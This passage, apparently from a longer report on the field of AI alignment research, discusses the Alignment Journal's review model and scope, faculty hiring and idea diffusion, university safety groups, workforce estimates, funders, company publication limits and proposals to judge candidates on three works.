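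In one ODYSSEY paper, Aryeh Brill models mathematically how a network of limited size divides its capacity between circuits for single tasks and circuits for general use. Brill reports in the abstract that general capabilities appear abruptly once the network reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, tells readers that nothing in the model learns, that the paper doesn't explain the sudden jump, and that it is unclear which settings of the model are realistic. An anonymous reviewer called the main result of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. The founders chose these examples to advertise the idea, so other reviews may be blander. They had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the wording, but report very few arguments.

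This could be the most valuable part of the plan, because AI tools can already do some of a reviewer's other work cheaply. The Alignment Journal's survey of such tools describes an experiment at AAAI's 2026 conference, where every paper sent for full review received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score. The reviews cost under $1 a paper. Authors and committee members who answered a questionnaire rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. The AI was weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Newer models may do better. For now, the founders plan to let everyone use AI. They also plan to give reviewers a specialised AI report, at about $30 a paper, but only after the reviewers have submitted their own reports.

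The Alignment Journal also uses language models to find reviewers, since an editor may not know which economist or physicist has the right expertise. The journal lists papers under review on its website, so anyone can volunteer to review them.

### Editors, advisers and money

The Alignment Journal has recruited several people who are well known outside alignment research. Its seven advisers include Paul Christiano, the prominent computer scientist Aaronson, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry. Arithmetic geometry is close to the top of Schlenker's ranking of mathematical subfields. The eight senior editors, who decide what to publish, include Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a chair of AAAI's alignment track. Others, such as Vanessa Kosoy, are better known within alignment than outside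 it.

Some of them also work for AI companies. Tsimerman is on OpenAI's safety team and Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind. The founders had not settled a policy on conflicts of interest when they published their plans.

According to the Alignment Journal, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations, paid for its first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. NTT Research, which employs managing editor Jess Riedel, provides in-kind support. Authors pay nothing, which makes it easy to submit, but the journal will need new grants to survive. *Distill*, the web journal that published the Circuits articles, also had prestigious editors, but it suspended publication in 2021 when its volunteers were exhausted.

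At first only invited authors could submit to *The Alignment Journal*. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that submissions were open. That day the journal's website listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. One is about when a panel of AI systems can safely approve another system's actions even though every member may be misaligned. Another extends a theorem that any sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its surroundings.

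### Can a journal win prestige in a conference field?

Hiring committees know what an ICML paper is worth, but the Alignment Journal has no track record. It is also archival, so authors can't publish the same work at a conference afterwards. They can extend a conference paper for the journal, but the new version must go well beyond the original, and adding omitted proofs isn't enough. Many students will therefore prefer a main conference, as language researchers increasingly do.

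The journal's chances look better among people who don't depend on those conferences. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists build careers on journal articles, and a paper at ICML may puzzle their colleagues. If the founders can persuade these researchers that the journal is serious, it could bring them into alignment research without requiring them to change how they publish. Independent researchers could also use it to show outsiders that experts have checked their work.

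The founders plan to accept papers at a modest standard and give awards to the best. They recognise that most of the prestige would then come from the editors' choice of winners, which is less open than ordinary review and harder to appeal.

Reinforcement learning researchers combine a journal's review with a conference's audience. They present papers at an annual conference, and the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) publishes them. Until October, the journal reviewed all the papers at once, so it often had to choose reviewers for their availability rather than their knowledge of the topic. It now accepts papers throughout the year, and authors whose papers are accepted by a set date present them at the next conference. The founders of the Alignment Journal have put off starting a conference, though ILIAD already runs one.

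### A scope that excludes benchmarks

The Alignment Journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Such claims include theorems and philosophical arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Papers must be correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors particularly welcome negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalise an idea.

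They reject several kinds of paper without review:

- benchmarks and datasets
- interpretability results that describe what someone found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that offer no conceptual advance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- training methods supported mainly by better performance

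These rules would have excluded the SafeBench winners and probably Anthropic's catalogue of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even Christiano's 2017 paper on RLHF might have had trouble getting accepted, since most of its evidence was benchmark scores. But the editors invite "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment" in leading models, so they will have to decide case by case whether an experiment is informative enough to qualify.

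Excluding this work makes some sense for a new journal. Benchmark papers can already be published at the main conferences, where a theorem about agents may go to reviewers who ask for experiments. A journal devoted to such questions could also give theorists what Schlenker calls focus, if they come to agree on which problems matter and check each other's proofs. The editors also require a claim that outlasts today's models, so a high benchmark score isn't enough to get a paper published.

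But Woodside's objection to the theorists, that mathematics had done little to advance deep learning, applies here too. A correct proof about an idealised agent may have no bearing on the systems companies build, and researchers usually find out by running experiments. If most experimenters publish elsewhere, the journal's authors may hear mainly from one another, the problem Krueger described in 2023. Public reviewer abstracts would help if reviewers use them to tell readers when an assumption is unrealistic, as Saurous did, and if the editors can find enough reviewers who don't already share the authors' outlook.

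For now, the editors are also unlikely to review papers on ethics, governance or how people interact with AI, so the journal will do little to connect alignment researchers with the FAccT community, which studies AI's effects on society. The editors say their choice of topics reflects the current board's expertise and that they may consider these subjects later.

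## Academic hiring, grants and company jobs

Journals and awards can make alignment research more respectable, but researchers also need salaries. University posts do more for a field's standing than most other jobs, because professors train students, review papers and vote on hiring. In AI safety, charities have funded much of the research, and companies employ many of the researchers.

### How a topic spreads through hiring

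*Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether research topics spread when one department hires another's graduates. The study used job and education records for 5,032 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada, and the titles of 200,476 papers by about half of those professors.

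The researchers picked five topics and asked experts for keywords to identify papers on each. They counted a department as adopting a topic when one of its professors first published on it. They attributed the adoption to hiring if that professor was a new hire who had already worked on the topic. Because publication lags behind research, papers published up to two years after the move also counted as earlier work. Of 241 adoptions, 88 (37%) came through hiring, and in 81% of those the topic moved from a more prestigious department to a less prestigious one.

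Some new hires would appear to bring a topic with them purely by chance. To estimate how many, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the titles among all the papers, left the dates alone and counted again:

| Topic | Adoptions through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
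| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Hiring made a statistically significant difference for every topic except deep learning. Deep learning may be an exception because it became so popular that existing professors took it up without waiting for a specialist to arrive, or because some hires were missing from the data.

The test can't show why a department hired a specialist. If its professors had already decided that quantum computing was important, the department hired the specialist partly because of the topic's status.

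Morgan and colleagues then simulated how far an idea would travel along the network of past hires. One department starts with the idea, and each department that adopts it has a single chance, with probability *p*, of passing it along each of its links. A better idea has a higher *p*. Ideas from prestigious departments travelled further than equally good ideas from elsewhere, and the advantage was largest for mediocre ideas. The results roughly followed a formula for an idea's effective probability of spreading:

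*p*\* = −*p* / ln(1 − *d*)

Here *d* is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. An idea with a *p* of 0.05 that starts in the top tenth has a *p*\* of 0.05/0.105, or about 0.47. To reach the same *p*\* from the fifth tenth, an idea would need a *p* of about 0.33. From the ninth tenth it would need 1.09, which is impossible for a probability.

Researchers also learn about ideas from papers, meetings and social media. When the simulation let ideas spread to departments outside the hiring network, the least prestigious departments did modestly better and the most prestigious kept their lead. But the simulation assumes good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere, and nobody can measure *p* for a real idea. The evidence from actual hires is stronger, though it covers only five topics in one discipline.

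### Where professors come from

A small share of departments trains most professors. For a 2015 study, Aaron Clauset and two colleagues collected the educational histories of 19,000 professors in computer science, business and history. According to CU Connections' *Clauset study*, a quarter of the universities had trained between 71% and 86% of the professors, depending on the field. The top ten departments had produced 1.6 to 3 times as many professors as the next ten. Morgan and colleagues note that 18 of the 205 computer science departments had trained half of the field's faculty.

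*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this research to every American university that awards PhDs, from 2011 to 2020. Five universities had trained one in eight of the country's tenure-track professors (*A handful of universities may control flow of ideas, people in academia*, CU Boulder, 2022).

Clauset doubts that the top ten departments are much better than the next ten, and concludes that social status affects hiring. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* that unequal numbers don't by themselves show that hiring is unfair. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose ability follows a bell curve in two equally large groups of graduates, and the average in the elite group is one standard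 deviation higher. If departments hire everyone at least two standard deviations above the ordinary group's average, they will take 15.9% of the elite group and 2.3% of the other, a ratio of about seven to one. Real graduates may not differ by that much.

The reason for the inequality hardly matters to someone who wants to spread a research topic. Either way, students from a safety group at a leading department are more likely to become professors, and will probably bring the subject to the departments that hire them.

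The concentration may be increasing. In Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that hiring is mostly at universities with large endowments and at the main state universities, while many others have cut back or stopped. He is writing for theorists and relies partly on anecdote. He also advises candidates to discuss AI in their applications, because departments need people to teach new AI degrees. That should help applicants who work on safety, although departments can fill these jobs with any AI researcher.

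### Safety groups at universities

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. In this case, the money came before the field's growth. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of CHAI's first PhD students, became a professor at MIT and started the Algorithmic Alignment Group there in 2021. His move from one leading department to another follows the route that Morgan and colleagues describe.

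Other groups have formed around Sharon Li at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, David Bau at Northeastern, Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon and Yaodong Yang at Peking University. David Krueger had a group at Cambridge before moving to Montreal. In late 2025, Transformer described Naomi Saphra as an incoming professor at Boston University.

But many people trained in these groups don't become professors. Rohin Shah went from CHAI to Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave left to found FAR.AI. Professors also leave, as Sam Bowman did when he moved to Anthropic. He had started an alignment group at New York University in 2022, and it had closed by 2024.

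These are individual cases. No one has systematically counted the professors who work on AI safety, new appointments in the field, or where those professors' students went. Someone could repeat Morgan and colleagues' study for alignment, but would have trouble choosing keywords because so many papers use "alignment" for ordinary training. Alignment may have come to resemble deep learning in their results, since students' interest in safety gives existing professors a reason to take it up even if no new colleague brings it to the department. More specialised areas, such as mathematical theories of agents, probably depend more on new appointments.

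### How many people work on safety

In 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety at roughly 70 organisations known for it, up from about 300 people in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy and other non-technical questions, up from 100. The technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, enough to double roughly every three and a half years. Around 125 of the 600 worked in university groups.

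These estimates come mostly from organisations' websites. They are probably too low for technical research because they leave out many Chinese groups and academics who study safety without calling it that. They include 10 people at CHAI, though one of its members put the number of technical researchers nearer 18. The non-technical figure may be too high for some policy centres, which also study subjects that have little to do with very capable AI.

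Far more people want to join the field than it can train. Transformer reports that MATS, the mentoring programme that brought many newcomers into interpretability, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which admits about 4% of applicants. MATS says its applications have grown by a factor of 1.8 a year, or about sixfold over three years, well below the 20-fold rise that Transformer reported. The number of researchers it supplies has grown by a factor of only 1.25 a year. Even at those rates, applicants per place triple in three years.

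A shortage of mentors is part of the reason. An experienced researcher can supervise only a few beginners properly, and experienced researchers are scarce in a field this young. People who run training programmes complain that the safety community gives the most status to researchers and less to people who start organisations or train others. If they are right, this difference in status discourages the work that would relieve the shortage.

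Many applicants go from one short fellowship to another. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a LessWrong post by Garg from December 2026, describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications. Garg used the lists of projects at MATS and three similar programmes to see which subjects senior researchers were choosing for newcomers. Those choices matter because a beginner's first project often becomes a speciality.

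### Who pays

The largest known charitable funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The publication Transformer calculates that it gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to organisations, universities and individuals working on the risks of advanced AI. The full amount is probably higher, because the team that funds fellowships, student groups and events gave over $150 million in 2025 alone, mostly for work related to AI.

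In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. About 60% named at least one programme it funded among their top four influences. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, while only 2% named MATS, which was then about two years old. Open Philanthropy found some of these people through the programmes, and respondents knew who was asking, so the survey probably overstates the programmes' influence. It also couldn't show what people would have done without the programmes.

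Grants to individuals can draw people into AI safety, but also out of universities. A personal grant allowed Marius Hobbhahn to switch to safety research during a PhD in machine learning. Hobbhahn then paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Students who follow this path contribute to safety research but may never supervise PhD students themselves.

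Governments have begun to fund AI safety research. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a joint programme with a budget of about $20 million. They announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, later that year. An NSF grant pays for a professor's students and also counts towards the professor's promotion.

The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, with money from government, charities and companies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen a first group of 60 projects in eight countries. The institute invites applications from mathematicians, economists and other specialists who have not worked on alignment before, so an economist can try the subject for a year or two without giving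 up a post in an economics department.

### What companies offer

The average PhD stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Companies also have far more computing power. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department can afford.

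Many researchers also believe they need to join a company to study the most advanced models. Krueger told Transformer that work done without access to them can feel less relevant. But access varies, and some company employees say they have little more than academics do. Someone studying how training changes a model's motives may need its weights and training records, though a university is good enough for a proof about debate or an experiment on small networks.

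Companies limit what their researchers can publish. DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules from about 2022, as they began to sell products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, remembers being fairly well protected from commercial pressure, but expects that researchers are harder to protect now. The former employee who complained about OpenAI's checks on drafts added that the process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", an effect that outsiders can't measure.

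Another former OpenAI researcher said that the company asked for much less evidence for papers about AI's benefits than for papers about its drawbacks. Even a mild preference of this kind can distort what outsiders read. Suppose a team completes five reassuring studies and five worrying ones, and the company releases all the reassuring studies but only one of the worrying ones. Readers will see five reassuring results out of six, even if every published study is sound.

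Company researchers do publish unwelcome results, as DeepMind's interpretability team did when sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods. But that result reflected badly on a research method and did not make a product look dangerous. The anonymous accounts come only from OpenAI, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Company jobs probably raise the status of alignment among students, who see that it can lead to a well-paid career at a famous lab. They do less for its position in universities. When Bowman's group closed, New York University lost a place where students could write a thesis on alignment.

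### Relying on a few donors

Most safety non-profits depend on donors connected to effective altruism, who also pay for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Transformer argues that American government agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so researchers who want to avoid companies and universities have few other places to work.

Funding for AI safety can stop suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable Future Fund, a large new donor to AI safety, resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Students starting a five-year PhD can't easily plan a career around such funding, and universities may hesitate to create permanent posts with it.

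Concentrated funding can also turn one donor's opinion into policy for the whole field. Some grantmakers have slowed the growth of new safety organisations because they feared rapid expansion would lower research quality. They may have been right, but an organisation that disagreed had few other donors to ask. Researchers who know what a donor believes may choose projects to match, even if the donor never asks them to.

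Defenders of these donors can reply that for years hardly anyone else would fund the work. Without the 2016 grant, CHAI might have been much smaller or never have opened. Scientists in other fields also rely on a few agencies, which have their own fashions. Transformer published this criticism of Coefficient Giving's influence even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder. That is only one favourable example, though, and journalists may feel freer to criticise a funder than researchers whose salaries depend on the next grant.

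The answer is less convincing for the future, now that governments and companies are interested. The Alignment Project spreads the cost among more donors, but they include OpenAI and Anthropic, and the research is partly about their systems. Fairness researchers faced the same difficulty when Google and other companies sponsored their conference. Several donors with different interests are still safer than one, as long as no single donor can veto a project.

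### Judging candidates on three works

Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016) used records of 2,659 computer science professors to model who gets hired where, and found that the prestige of candidates' universities and how much they had published mattered most. AI now makes it much easier to publish a lot, which gives hiring committees their own reason to change how they choose candidates.

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, November 2026) endorses a proposal from a group of professors in theoretical computer science. They want hiring committees to consider any number of works that a candidate produced before July 2026, but at most three produced since then, chosen by the candidate. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those three works, for example through blackboard talks or longer mathematical interviews. The STOC conference applies a similar idea by limiting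 each author to five submissions.

Fortnow explains why other evidence about candidates is getting weaker. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so a committee can't tell from a paper who did most of the work. Candidates can disclose how they used AI, but once committees rely on these statements, candidates will word them to their own advantage. Recommendation letters were already inflated, and AI now seems to write many of them. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates know their own research, but expects departments to dislike the idea.

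Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a few selected publications, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three. But only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did the same, and some committee members still counted papers until a colleague reminded them of the rules. As a department chair, Fortnow asked candidates for a single paper, but it wasn't clear that anyone always read it.

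The proposal would help people who do slow work, though less than it may seem. Suppose one candidate writes twelve quick papers in the time another writes three slow ones, and each paper has a 20% chance of being excellent. Under the new rule both submit three, so the first no longer gets credit for volume. But the first has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) of having at least one excellent paper, and the second has only a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3). The second candidate would match the first only if each slow paper had a 59% chance of being excellent, about three times the chance for a quick one. A committee that counts papers would prefer the first candidate even then.

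Morgan and colleagues recommended something similar in 2018 for a different reason. In their simulations, very good ideas spread widely from almost any department, while the spread of weaker ideas depended on the department's prestige. They therefore suggested rewarding researchers for a few high-quality studies instead of many small ones, which would give people at less famous universities a better chance.

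For conceptual research on alignment, much depends on who sits on the hiring committee. A candidate who has spent three years trying to define when an AI system is deceptive should do well in a long interview with someone who knows the problem. A committee of machine learning researchers may be unable to tell whether the definition is an important advance or an elaborate restatement of something obvious. If they can no longer count papers and don't trust the recommendation letters, they may put more weight on where the candidate studied. Departments could invite an outside expert to the interview, but most such experts work at companies and non-profits, and few have sat on a hiring committee.
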